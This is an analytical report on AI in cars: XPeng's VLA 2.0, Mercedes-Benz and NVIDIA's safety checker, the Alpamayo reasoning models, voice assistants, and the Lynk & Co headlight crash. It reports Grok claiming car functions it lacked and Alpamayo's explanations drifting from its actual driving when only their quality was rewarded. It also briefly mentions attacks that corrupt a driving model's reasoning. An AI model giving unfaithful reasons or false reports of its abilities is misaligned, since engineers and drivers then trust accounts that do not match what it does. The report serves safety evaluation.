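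XPeng's first reason for removing language is delay. Liu told Electrek that the cameras supply about two billion visual tokens a second, while the steering and pedals need only 10 or 20. Writing a sentence between the two adds computation, and a language model writes one token at a time. The second reason is lost information, as Leggett reports in *Xpeng outlines AI-powered VLA 2.0 intelligent driving architecture* (2026). The sentence "a cyclist on the right is slowing" omits the cyclist's exact distance and speed, and a planner that received only the sentence could not recover them. But few designs give the planner only a sentence. Li Auto's earlier planner, for example, received the VLM's advice alongside its other inputs, so it lost no information.

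The argument about delay applies more widely. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG's Second-Gen VLA Smart Driving Mileage Share Exceeds 50% in First Month*, VLA 2.0 reaches a decision in under 80 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.1 metres in that time, compared with at least 7 metres while a typical onboard VLM writes an answer. Removing language cannot explain the whole difference, because XPeng also rewrote the software that runs the model on its own Turing chip. Li Auto's first VLA kept language and completed ten cycles a second on a chip from 2022. Cycle rate and delay are different measures, but that result suggests careful engineering can remove much of the delay that language adds.

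The rest of XPeng's case is about scale. In November 2025 the company reported that it had nearly 100 million driving clips and a data-centre model with 72 billion weights, which it could retrain fully every five days. It compared the clips to the extreme situations a person would meet in 65,000 years of driving. The cars run a smaller model with billions of weights, which XPeng distils from the large one, according to AutoLab. Nobody has to label the clips, so XPeng can use far more of them. But an unlabelled clip shows only what a driver did, so the model has to infer from many examples which feature of the scene mattered.

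### Experiments with and without language

In their survey, Guo and Su group designs like XPeng's with models that reason in numbers instead of text. These models typically run five to ten times as fast as those that write out their reasoning, and one of them, LaRA-VLA, cut delay by 90%. The survey's results on driving quality differ less. Three of them come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path in a short simulation where other road users don't react to the car, while Bench2Drive tests a car in simulated traffic that does react.

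| System | Use of language while driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LaST-VLA | Reasoning without text | 91.3 on NAVSIM |
| DualDriveVLA | VLM in about 15% of scenarios | 91.0 on NAVSIM |
| HybridDriveVLA | VLM in every scenario | 92.1 on NAVSIM |
| Orion-Lite | None | Beat its 7-billion-weight teacher on Bench2Drive |
| MindDrive | Language model with 0.5 billion weights, always on | Matched a system with a 7-billion-weight language model on Bench2Drive |

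DualDriveVLA and HybridDriveVLA come from the same research team, so they are the closest comparison on NAVSIM. Even so, the 1.1-point gap between them may not come from language. HybridDriveVLA keeps the better of two paths, and a second planner without language might have helped as much.

Orion-Lite is better evidence for XPeng, because it has no language component and still beat its teacher model, which has one. The result shows that a car can drive without a language component. It is still unclear whether engineers can also leave language out of training, because Orion-Lite learned from that teacher. Guo and Su report that language used only in training helped driving models cope with unfamiliar cities and rare manoeuvres.

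LaST-VLA suggests a possible substitute, which is to train the model's implicit tokens to represent the geometry and motion of the scene. Without something specific to represent, the tokens carried little useful information. XPeng has a similar method, X-Foresight, which trains the driving model to predict what its cameras will see next as well as what the car should do. To predict a cyclist's movement, a model must represent the cyclist in some form, even if it doesn't use language.

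Predicting movement does not teach a model what a sign permits, and standard driving benchmarks rarely test that. Guo and Su cite a finding that a planner could largely solve a widely used benchmark by following its lane and checking for collisions. In another finding they cite, leading models that handle images and text planned paths well but did much worse when traffic rules conflicted. The survey identifies no controlled study that measures both abilities together. High benchmark scores from models without language are therefore weak evidence against Li Auto's argument, which concerns objects and situations the car has never encountered.

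### Written reasons as safety evidence

If VLA 2.0 entered the bus lane at 8:50, a written reason such as "lane open from eight" would suggest to engineers that it had misread the sign, not made a planning error. Without text, they have to run experiments to find out which fault occurred. They also lose one way to find regressions, which is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and look for scenes where the path is the same but the stated reason has changed. The new version might, for example, be stopping for the wrong reason.

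Text can also help while the car is moving. Guo and Su describe software that checks a model's description of the scene before it reaches the controls, which works only if the model produces a description. In *2026年主流车企城市NOA试驾报告*, a securities analyst's report on road tests, 黄 (2026) argues that engineers can correct a system faster when they can see why it acted. 黄 calls interpretability, low delay and good handling of unfamiliar scenes an "impossible triangle" because makers struggle to achieve all three at once.

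XPeng accepts part of this criticism. In June, XPENG (2026) called interpretability "critical" for tuning the software, winning users' trust and speeding up upgrades. The company announced a technical report on X-Mind, a method that displays the intermediate steps behind a driving decision. According to AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils X-Mind predictive world model for autonomous driving*, X-Mind uses a "visual" chain of thought, in which the steps are images.

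Predicted images are easier to check than sentences because engineers can automatically compare them with what the cameras record a few seconds later. If the model predicts that a cyclist will keep straight and the cyclist turns, engineers can measure the error. But a predicted image of an empty bus lane doesn't show whether the model has interpreted the sign beside it correctly.

A stronger reply in XPeng's defense is that a model's written reason may not be the cause of its action. Unlike XPeng's model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion weights, can return a written "chain of causation" along with a path. NVIDIA says a reasoning model with 32 billion weights interprets the scene, and a second part, with 2 billion, turns its internal representations into the path, so the path doesn't have to follow from the written explanation. The model could write that it is slowing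 for a cyclist when it is slowing because the car ahead has braked. Both the explanation and the path would look right in that scene, and the mismatch would appear only in a scene with the cyclist but without the other car.

Engineers can test for this by deleting the cyclist from the written reasoning, leaving the images alone, and checking whether the path changes. If it doesn't, the sentence about the cyclist didn't influence the path. The result probably varies between models. Guo and Su review attacks in which corrupting a driving model's reasoning also corrupted its path, so the reasoning did influence the driving in those models. That makes the reasoning worth auditing, but it also lets a false statement change where the car goes. According to their survey, false statements can arise without an attacker because training on language rewards descriptions that sound typical of a scene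 even when they don't match what is in view.

Written reasons can therefore serve as leads to investigate in a safety case, but a plausible explanation should not count as proof that the model understood the scene. Engineers can test this more directly, without relying on a written explanation, by taking a recording of the bus-lane street, changing only the hours on the sign and checking whether the car changes its path. XPeng could run this test on VLA 2.0, since it already uses X-World, a model that generates driving video, for simulated tests. It also uses X-World for reinforcement learning, so, as at Li Auto, an error in the simulator could affect both the training and the test.

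XPeng also has a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to understand the driving model. Liu told Electrek that the main system uses only cameras, while radar and ultrasonic sensors serve a separate system for emergency braking and steering. He said the driving model would never be good enough to make this separate system unnecessary. It may prevent a collision when the driving model fails to react, but it wouldn't stop the car from entering an empty bus lane, where there is nothing to hit.

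### The releases of 2026

XPeng changed VLA 2.0 quickly before and after its release. The company counted 468 iterations, or almost four a day, in the 120 days before its press event on 2 March, according to ChinaEV Home's *Xpeng Unveils Second-Gen VLA, Claims Fivefold Edge in Race to L4 Autonomy* (2026). Monika's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* reports that more than 200 media outlets then received test drives, and that 732 shops offered them to the public from 11 March.

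| Start | Release | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | First general release of VLA 2.0 | P7, G7 and X9 in the Ultra trim |
| 31 May | OTA 6.2.0 | 2026 G6, G9 and P7+ in the Ultra and Ultra SE trims |
| 22 September | XOS 6.3.0 | Ultra and Ultra SE trims, with a distilled "Lite" version for Max trims with one Turing chip |

The journalists tested an earlier build than the one customers received. Gasgoo's *Behind the 22 Questions* (2026) reports that they drove the 13th branch of the second version, while the March release was the 28th branch of the fourth. Liu mentioned this to rebut the suspicion that XPeng had given the press a special edition, and said the later build was more stable. It may well have been, but a good test drive in early March could not have revealed any regression introduced after the earlier build.

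XPeng had planned to update the G6, G9 and P7+ in April. Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Rolls Out OTA 6.2.0 with Full-Scenario VLA 2.0 ADAS* (2026) reports that the company sent the update in batches from 31 May and expected to finish by 15 June. The update added driving without a set route and let drivers start the system while in park. The announcement gave no condition for stopping the rollout if the first cars showed a fault.

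The September update changed the model itself. It can now use the previous 30 seconds of driving and predict other road users' movements up to six seconds ahead, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026), and the onboard model is 3.5 times its former size. Results from the spring version are therefore limited evidence about the September version. The memory could help the car account for a child who disappears behind a van, but it also creates a new kind of error, in which the car reacts to something that is no longer there.

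The update also gave language a larger role in controlling the car. Lei Tech describes a "Master Agent" that combines the driving model with a VLM, so a driver can tell the car to stop, park or add a destination. As with Li Auto's spoken commands, a misunderstood request can now affect where the car goes.

Accounts differ on when older cars with two NVIDIA Orin-X chips get the Lite version. AutoLab reports that they received it in September, but CleanTechnica's *XPENG Drives Physical AI To Next Level* (2026) gave a date later in the year. Lei Tech lists the Lite version only for Max cars with a Turing chip, which makes the later date more likely.

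Volkswagen is the first outside customer for VLA 2.0 and plans to use it in cars in China in 2027. Liu told Electrek that XPeng already updates more than 20 car models, so one or two more would be nothing new. That may be true of training, but a Volkswagen with different brakes and camera positions is a new case for validation, because results from XPeng's own cars can't establish how the model will drive it.

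European owners received different software. In March, XPENG (2026) announced XOS 5.8.7 for Europe, which reduced unnecessary slowing in adaptive cruise control and small steering movements on straight roads. VLA 2.0 still needs regulatory approval there. *小鹏加速高阶智驾出海，第二代VLA模型在德国通过本地化测试* (于, 2026) reported that XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, carried out the company's own acceptance test in Munich on 14 July. XPeng used the same model as in China and said it recognised complex local signs without much extra training data. This would be good evidence that the model can generalise without language if the company published which signs it tested and how often the car obeyed them. In October, TechNode's *XPENG targets 2027 European launch for advanced driver-assistance system* (2026) reported that XPeng was still working with regulators on a launch the following year.

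### What XPeng's performance figures measure

XPeng produced almost all the evidence that VLA 2.0 drives better than earlier systems. In March, XPENG (2026) reported a 23% improvement in "driving efficiency" without naming the baseline system. It also described a test in Guangzhou's evening rush hour, in which VLA 2.0 made better progress than conventional Level 2 systems and robotaxis and came close to experienced drivers, but it didn't give the number of trips. Monika adds that the efficiency gain came "while maintaining safety benchmarks", but doesn't name the benchmarks. Efficiency doesn't measure safety, because a car can save time by pulling into smaller gaps as well as by hesitating less at an empty junction.

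Internet Info Agency (2026) lists further company figures from the same event, in which harsh braking fell by 99%, abrupt acceleration by 98%, jerky manoeuvres by 89% and "safety takeovers" by 60%. These figures also come without a baseline, distance or definition. The first three mainly describe comfort, while the takeover figure, which is the closest to a measure of safety, improved the least.

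A fall in harsh braking is welcome if the old system often braked for nothing, but some hard stops are necessary. Suppose the old version braked hard 1,000 times over some distance and 30 of those stops prevented a collision. A 99% reduction would leave only 10 hard stops, so the new version would go through at least 20 of the 30 dangerous situations without braking hard. It might notice them sooner and slow gently, which would be safer, but the braking figure would fall just as much if it failed to react. To tell the two apart, XPeng would have to count necessary and unnecessary stops separately and also report near-collisions.

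He Xiaopeng's statement that VLA 2.0 was nearly five times ahead of the best competitors has a similar problem. Liu said that on the same roads at the same times, competitors' cars averaged four to six more takeovers than XPeng's. That difference can't be converted to a ratio without knowing how many takeovers XPeng's car needed. If it needed one, the others needed five to seven, and "five times" is fair. If it needed ten, they needed 14 to 16, or about one and a half times as many.

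XPeng released the first figures from customers' cars in May. It said that interventions per 100 kilometres had fallen by 25.87% from one month to the next, and that the system was driving more than half of the distance covered. Drivers may have intervened less because the car made fewer mistakes, because they had come to tolerate behaviour that worried them at first, or because they used the system more on easy roads.

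Outside tests are few and short. Electrek's reporter drove with the system for 40 minutes in Beijing and found it comparable to version 14 of Tesla's FSD. 黄 tested a beta version and noted that the car made fewer pointless lane changes and no longer stopped abruptly when meeting oncoming cars on narrow roads. Dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out suddenly, are too rare to test in a short drive, and smooth driving otherwise reveals little about how the system would handle them.

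XPeng claimed that the September version improved "comprehensive safety capability" 20-fold, according to 吴 (2026) in *小鹏第二代VLA大模型迎来首次重大升级 AI开始理解"时间*. The article doesn't explain how the company calculated the figure. If it meant 20 times fewer dangerous errors on the road, XPeng could support it with the number of such errors per million kilometres for the March and September versions.

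## Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA: a learned driving model checked by a second system

XPeng's separate emergency system acts when the driving model fails to react. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA go further in their software for the CLA saloon, where a conventionally engineered safety system runs all the time alongside the end-to-end model that drives the car. NVIDIA calls this system a "parallel classical safety stack" and says it keeps the car within defined limits.

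MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO is a Level 2 system that follows the navigation route through city streets, including turns, lane changes and traffic lights. Its release in Western markets has been delayed several times. Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving* (2026) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date, while NVIDIA's January announcement gave the end of the year for the United States. In May, Reuters' *Mercedes targets year-end Germany rollout for urban assisted driving in race* (2026) reported a planned start in selected German cities at the end of 2026. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, updated in November, gives the latest general dates.

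| Market | Availability as of November 2026 | Software partner |
|---|---|---|
| China | On sale since the end of 2025 | Momenta |
| United States | Planned for the first half of 2027 | NVIDIA |
| Germany | Early access for selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich planned for the end of 2026, general release in the first half of 2027 | NVIDIA |

The early-access plan comes from La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, an October article that also describes the system as already launched in North America, which Mercedes-Benz's page contradicts. The Chinese customers who have the system use software from Momenta, a Chinese company in which Mercedes-Benz has invested since 2017, so their experience is weak evidence about NVIDIA's model or its checker.

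Western customers' cars, apart from any early-access cars, have therefore had no NVIDIA-based city driving for later updates to improve. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE* (2026), a factsheet from April, describes a simpler package that keeps its distance, centres the car in its lane and changes lanes when the driver taps the indicator. The factsheet mentions spare computing power for "regular over-the-air updates" but lists no change that an update has made to the car's driving. Some owners may never get the city system, because early cars reportedly lack the cameras, wiring and computer it needs (Tarantas News, *The New CLA EQ Lands With a Catch*).

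The computer's capacity is also unclear. CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Launches Parking Lot to Destination Driver Assist in USA* (2026) gave 508 TOPS in January, but Mercedes-Benz now gives exactly half that, 254, so the plan may have changed from two chips to one. Capacity matters for updates because a larger driving model would leave less computing time for anything that shares its chip.

### How a checker handles a cut-in

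Neither company's announcements explain which rules the checker applies or how it overrules the driving model. The general method is well known, however, and repeats many times a second:

1. The learned model proposes a path, which is a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.
2. The checker estimates where the road, other vehicles and obstacles are, and predicts where the vehicles could go.
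3. It tests each point on the path against rules on distance, speed and obstacles.
4. If the path passes, the car follows it. If only the speed is wrong, the checker can keep the steering and slow the car down. If a small change isn't enough, it substitutes a simple fallback, such as braking in the lane.

A common distance rule requires enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes hard:

$$d_{\min} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2c}$$

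Here $v$ is the car's speed, $u$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, $t$ is the delay before the car's brakes act, and $b$ and $c$ are the rates at which the car and the vehicle ahead can brake. The rule adds the distance the car covers during the delay to the difference between the two vehicles' braking distances.

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour (33.3 metres per second) on a motorway when a van travelling at 100 (27.8 metres per second) moves into its lane, 25 metres ahead. The learned model outputs a plan to hold the car's speed for one second and then slow gently, at 1 metre per second squared. If the van's speed stays constant, the car gains 21 metres on it before their speeds match, and avoids a collision by 4 metres.

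With a delay of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared for both vehicles, the rule requires 38 metres at the moment of the cut-in. The van has cut in closer than that, so no path can satisfy the rule immediately, and the checker needs another rule for how quickly the car must restore the distance. The proposed path never restores it. When the speeds match, the rule still requires 14 metres and the car has only 4.

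The checker keeps the model's steering but replaces its speeds with immediate braking at 3 metres per second squared. The car meets the distance rule after about 1.3 seconds and is 20 metres behind the van when their speeds match. If the van now brakes as hard as it can, the car stops with 6 metres to spare. At the model's original speeds, the car would have hit the van while going about 14 kilometres an hour faster than it.

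These results depend on how hard the vehicles are assumed to brake. On a wet road where both can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, the same rule requires 51 metres at the cut-in instead of 38. A checker set for a dry road would accept gaps that are too short in the wet.

### What carries over to a new model

Engineers can inspect a distance rule line by line and test it on thousands of simulated cut-ins, and this evidence doesn't depend on the driving model's weights. If an update replaces the model but not the checker, the part of the safety case that covers the rule can remain valid. This is an advantage over a design in which retraining may affect every safeguard at once.

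The overall risk can still rise. Suppose the old model proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 kilometres and the checker misses one in 100 of them. The car then follows a dangerous path once every million kilometres. If the new model proposes dangerous paths five times as often and the checker still misses one in 100, the car follows one every 200,000 kilometres.

Updating the driving model can also change the checker's miss rate, because engineers measured that rate on the old model's mistakes. If the old model mainly erred by following too closely, a distance rule would catch most of its errors. A new model might keep better distances but misjudge who has priority at a junction, which the rule may not cover. The maker therefore has to test each new model together with the checker.

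Engineers can also use the checker in those tests by running the old and new models in simulation or shadow mode and counting how often it would have stepped in. A higher count for the new model is a clear warning, but a lower count is harder to interpret because the model may be driving better or may be making mistakes that the rules don't describe.

All of this depends on the checker's inputs also staying the same. If the checker gets its list of nearby vehicles from a neural network that the update retrained, the same checking code can produce different decisions. NVIDIA did not specify in its announcement which components the two systems share.

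### What a checker can miss

If both systems rely on the same sensors, the check can fail even when their code is separate. In the cut-in example, if both systems misjudged the 25-metre gap as 45 metres, the checker would accept the gentle path because it would appear to satisfy the distance rule throughout. The car has ten cameras, five radar sensors and 12 ultrasonic sensors, so a checker that relied on radar could catch a camera error. But Mercedes-Benz says all the sensors feed one computer and doesn't explain which data each system uses.

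A distance rule also can't detect errors of interpretation. Suppose a temporary sign at motorway roadworks lowers the limit to 60 and the learned model reads it as 80. If the lane ahead is clear, a path at 80 passes every distance and obstacle check, as well as a speed check that uses the permanent limit from a map. To catch the mistake, the checker would have to read the sign too, probably with another learned model that could make the same error.

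The same roadworks could cause a needless intervention. Temporary yellow lines may lead traffic across the old white ones, and a checker that enforces the white lines would reject the correct path. If it then brakes, the driver behind may not expect it. The checker could also brake unnecessarily in the cut-in example, because a van that changes lanes is often accelerating and the gap may soon reopen on its own. Looser rules would reduce these interventions but let through a larger number of dangerous paths.

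Public evidence on how the Mercedes-Benz system manages these trade-offs comes mainly from short demonstrations. A reviewer for the car site Edmunds rode as a passenger for about 50 minutes on a route Mercedes-Benz had chosen, with a member of the development team beside him. In San Jose, La Rocco found that the car waited longer than necessary, left gaps unused and kept to the speed limits. In Berlin it handled reversing trucks and yellow roadwork markings, but it took one right turn a little too quickly and a cyclist had to swerve around it.

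In that incident, the combined system allowed a manoeuvre that forced someone else to react. The checker may have misjudged the cyclist's position, applied too short a distance or had no suitable rule. Mercedes-Benz could find out which from the car's recordings.

Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-testing programme, named the CLA the Best Performer of 2025, and NVIDIA credits its own software for the accident-avoidance part of the score. The award is good evidence of how the car's emergency functions perform in standard tests, but it doesn't cover a whole drive through a city or driving models that arrive in later updates.

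### Whether Alpamayo drives customers' cars

In January 2026, NVIDIA launched Alpamayo, the family of reasoning VLAs that now includes Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA says chief executive Jensen Huang announced at the launch that the CLA would be the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Huang also listed Alpamayo as part of the full driving software, along with a "policy and safety evaluator" and the classical tools. Many readers would conclude from these statements that the reasoning model drives the car.

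NVIDIA's written material contradicts this. The launch text in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* describes the models as teachers for smaller ones "rather than running directly in-vehicle". NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (August 2026) calls them "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". It says the first production cars with distilled versions are expected in late 2026 or early 2027, but doesn't name the cars. It lists Mercedes-Benz as a partner for NVIDIA's car platform, not for Alpamayo.

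Developers use the large Alpamayo models to train smaller models and for testing, but the large models do not run in customers' cars. The CLA may have a model distilled from Alpamayo when the city system goes on sale. That would fit both Huang's remark and the timetable, but neither company has confirmed it.

In November NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version that can run in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes the model, which has 2 billion weights and writes out its reasoning only when needed. On the Thor chip, it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a driving path. NVIDIA offers it to developers as a basis for their own driving software. The CLA that La Rocco tried in San Jose had the older Orin chip.

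### What the Alpamayo experiments found

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is the main paper on the first model, which NVIDIA later renamed Alpamayo 1. NVIDIA trained it on driving recordings from 25 countries and on 700,000 clips with written reasons. For each clip, a person or a language model chose a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding, and explained it using only what was visible in the two seconds before. This prevented explanations that relied on later events, such as a pedestrian appearing after the decision.

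Reinforcement learning then rewarded the quality of the written reasons and their consistency with the path. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple program checked whether the action in the text matched the path, for instance whether the path brought the car to a stop when the text described stopping.

| Training of the 0.5-billion-weight model | Grade for reasons | Match between text and path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
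|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With an added reward for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With an added safety reward | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only good reasons, the explanations improved but matched the driving less often. An engineer who read only the text would have thought the model had become easier to trust. Rewarding explanations that matched the driving corrected this, but that reward covers only what the car does, so a model that gives a false reason for the right action still receives it in full. Rewarding safe paths directly reduced close encounters the most.

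The researchers also tested whether reasoning improved driving when the model controlled a simulated car. They used 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, 25 minutes of driving in all, to compare Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same clips without the reasons.

| Result in simulation | Without reasoning | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
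| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between events of either kind | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, without close encounters that were others' fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The model with reasoning left the road about a third less often, a promising result for such a small test. It had close encounters in roughly one fewer scenario out of 75, a difference well within the margins of error. NVIDIA's August summary describes the 35% improvement as a reduction in close encounters, but in the paper that figure is for leaving the road.

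The simulator also limits what the result can show. Other road users only repeated their recorded movements, and the researchers excluded events in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded route. This was a sensible guard against unreliable images, but it may also have removed some of the worst failures.

A test car running Alpamayo-R1 drove through city traffic without human intervention. The paper doesn't give the distance or number of trips, or compare the car with one whose model lacked reasoning. The drive shows that the model can work in a real car, but it can't support the paper's conclusion that the improvements in simulation carried over to the road. The researchers measured a response time of 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, including 70 milliseconds to write out the model's reasoning.

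Later versions did better in the same simulator. NVIDIA reports average distances between events of 0.73 kilometres for Alpamayo 1, 1.37 for version 1.5 and 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super, the last measured over 913 scenarios. But a high score in this simulator doesn't require a large reasoning model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only model that beat both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 there after less than a day of training on eight chips. It has 68 million weights, less than 1% of their size.

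Alpamayo may still help a carmaker prepare an update. It can label recordings, search them for rare situations, and produce reference paths and reasons to grade a smaller model against. The labels need checking, since those from Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' annotations, according to NVIDIA.

Using Alpamayo both to train a student model and to evaluate it carries the same risk as training and testing in one simulator. If Alpamayo misreads the temporary sign at the roadworks, the student model can learn the same error and still score well. Engineers would need test scenes in which people, not Alpamayo, had established what the sign meant to find the error before release.

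## Voice assistants added by update: Gemini in Volvo and General Motors cars, Grok in Teslas

Some language models added to customers' cars by update play no part in driving. In April 2026, GM announced that about four million of its cars in the United States were eligible for Gemini, Google's conversational AI model, roughly four times as many as received Li Auto's distilled VLA (GM, 2026). Gemini works through the infotainment system, which handles music, maps and messages, and it doesn't steer or brake. It can still contribute to a crash if it distracts the driver, gives wrong advice that the driver follows, or switches off something the driver needs.

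### What the assistants can use and control

Volvo and General Motors both offer Gemini through Google built-in, the Google software on their cars' screens, where it replaces Google Assistant. Volvo began with customers in the United States and included cars from as early as 2020, while General Motors supports cars from model year 2022 onward. Tesla's assistant is Grok, made by the AI company xAI. It needs an AMD processor, which Teslas have had since about December 2021, according to Tesla Oracle's *Grok AI comes to Tesla vehicles in Europe*.

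| | Gemini in Volvos | Gemini in General Motors cars | Grok in Teslas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to existing cars | United States, from spring 2026 | United States, from spring 2026 | United States, July 2025; Europe, from February 2026 |
| Information it uses | Google Maps and text messages; on some models, the owner's manual and battery data | The same | Online information, navigation and facts about the car |
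| What it can operate | Navigation, messages and media; on some models, heating and defroster | Navigation, messages, media, heating, defroster and seat heaters | Navigation, calls, music, climate and glovebox |
| Where the model runs | Mainly on remote servers | Mainly on remote servers | Remotely, through xAI |
| Can it change the route? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exterior cameras | Only in a demonstration on the new EX60 | Not among the announced functions | Not among the announced functions |

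Accounts differ on whether Gemini can adjust the temperature in General Motors cars. Kelley Blue Book's *Some GM cars already on the road to get AI assistant* reported that it would not change the temperature or drive mode. But *Google Gemini*, a support page from GM's Buick brand, lists "It is freezing in here" and "My windshield is foggy" among the things a driver can say. Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, explains that Gemini responds to such remarks by turning up the heat and switching on the defroster, so the driver doesn't have to name a control.

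Tesla has expanded what Grok can do through successive updates. Grok could only talk when it arrived in American Teslas in July 2025, and an update at the end of that year let it set destinations. Navigation was still all it could control when it reached Europe, according to Heise's *Tesla releases AI chatbot Grok for vehicles in Europe*. Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* (2026) reports that Tesla added control of phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox in July 2026. At worst, the first version could give a wrong answer, so a safety assessment of it would not have covered most of what the latest version can do.

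All three assistants depend on a data connection. Without one, Buick promises only the limited functions that Google Assistant already had offline, and Grok does not work at all. Google or xAI can change a model on its own servers without sending the car anything. The car's signature check would not detect such a change, because it covers only the files the car installs. A carmaker that has tested an assistant on a set of spoken requests therefore can't assume that it will interpret them the same way a few months later.

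### Distraction

Volvo Cars says Gemini makes everyday interactions "less distracting", and GM promises conversation with "hands on the wheel and eyes on the road". Neither announcement gives measurements to support this. The claim is plausible for tasks drivers would otherwise do by hand, since asking for a café along the route requires less looking at the screen than typing its name.

But General Motors also suggests that drivers use Gemini to debate big ideas or prepare to ask the boss for a promotion. Few people would do either on a touchscreen while driving, so these uses should be compared with driving and doing nothing else. Total distraction can rise even if each task becomes easier. Suppose a driver uses the touchscreen three times an hour and looks away for eight seconds each time, or 24 seconds an hour. If voice control cuts each glance to two seconds but the driver makes 15 requests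 an hour, the total rises to 30 seconds.

Measuring how long drivers look away also misses part of the problem, because a driver can watch the road and still react late while thinking about something else. Researchers could have the same people drive a simulated route with no other task, with the touchscreen, with the old assistant and with the new one, in random order. In a common test of mental load, drivers press a button each time they notice a small light or vibration, which occurs every few seconds. Slow or missed responses show that the other task is taking up attention. Researchers would also record how quickly drivers brake for a vehicle ahead. If conversation delayed braking by 0.3 seconds, a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about eight metres further before braking.

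Such an experiment should include requests that the assistant misunderstands, because correcting the assistant may take more attention than making the original request. It should also continue after the conversation ends, in case drivers keep thinking about the answer.

Longer conversations should be tested separately. Gemini Live, a mode for free-flowing talk, keeps the microphone open so that the driver needn't repeat "Hey Google". Unlike a passenger, an assistant without access to the cameras can't see a difficult junction coming and stop talking. Engineers could have it pause when the car brakes sharply or the driver indicates, since the car already detects both.

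### Wrong answers

Google warns that Gemini "should not be relied on for critical information or safety-related matters while driving", but drivers can't always tell which questions the warning covers. Agnihotri's examples include asking how to prepare for a car wash, where a wrong answer is harmless. A driver might just as naturally ask about a red warning light on the dashboard. If the assistant mistakes a brake fault for a service reminder, the driver may keep driving with failing brakes.

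Gemini draws some of these answers from the carmaker's own manual, which should make them more accurate as long as the manual is updated along with the car's software. One version of Tesla's help page *Grok* states that the assistant "does not issue commands to your vehicle", which stopped being true when an update allowed it to set destinations. An assistant that still relied on that wording would misinform the driver about what it can do.

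Grok has also made the opposite mistake. Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* cites a CNBC test drive in April 2026 in which Grok claimed it could perform functions that it did not yet have, such as adjusting the seats or climate. A driver will notice a seat that hasn't moved, and little harm is done, but may wait for a misted windscreen to clear without realising that the defroster is off. Engineers can prevent this error by letting the assistant report success only after the relevant part of the car confirms the change.

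Drivers could ask new kinds of question if the assistant had access to the car's cameras. Volvo Cars' *Hey Google, can I park here?* describes a demonstration in which Gemini used the EX60's cameras, with the driver's permission, to interpret parking signs. InsideEVs' *The Volvo EX60 Can 'See' The World And Chat With You* reports that the companies would not say when customers might get the feature. A misread parking sign usually costs the driver a fine, but Volvo also imagines drivers asking for help with lane markings, and a wrong answer about them could lead a driver into oncoming traffic.

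### The Lynk & Co crash

On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on an unlit Chinese motorway asked a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric crossover, to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights too. Global Times reports that attempts to switch them back on failed and the car hit a guardrail. No one was injured, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

The evidence is unusually good for an incident first reported on social media. The Drive's *Driver crashes after unintentionally disabling headlights with a voice command* cites dashcam footage of the crash and the maker's acknowledgement. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), Mu Jun, a deputy general manager at the maker's sales company, apologised the next evening and confirmed that a voice command had switched off the headlights of a moving car. It is less certain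 that darkness alone caused the crash, and InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* calls that link alleged.

It is also unclear whether the Z20's assistant used a large language model, but the same failure could occur with or without one. Any voice assistant will sometimes make mistakes when turning sound into words or words into a command. In a separate article, Internet Info Agency (2026) identified flaws in both steps and in the control logic behind them. The Z20 runs many functions on a central computer, and its software had not adequately separated permission to control safety-critical lighting from permission to control other functions.

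That separation was the missing safeguard. Hardly any driver wants to turn off the headlights at speed on a dark road, so the car should have refused the command, however it arose. Better language understanding would make such errors rarer, but the car would still need to refuse the command when they happened. If drivers of four million cars each made five requests a day, and the assistant dangerously misinterpreted one in ten million, two drivers a day would still face such an error on average. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who took three seconds to find the light switch would travel 83 metres in the dark.

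Lynk & Co sent out a correction almost immediately. While the car is moving, drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand. To check this rule, engineers need to establish that no spoken request can turn off the headlights of a moving car, which doesn't require trying every phrase a driver might use.

The repair was quick, but it did not cover cars from other makers. Internet Info Agency reported that the command "Turn off all lights" could cause a similar problem in the Zeekr 001, and InsideEVs mentions owners' tests that suggested faults in other brands too.

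### Limiting what a spoken command can do

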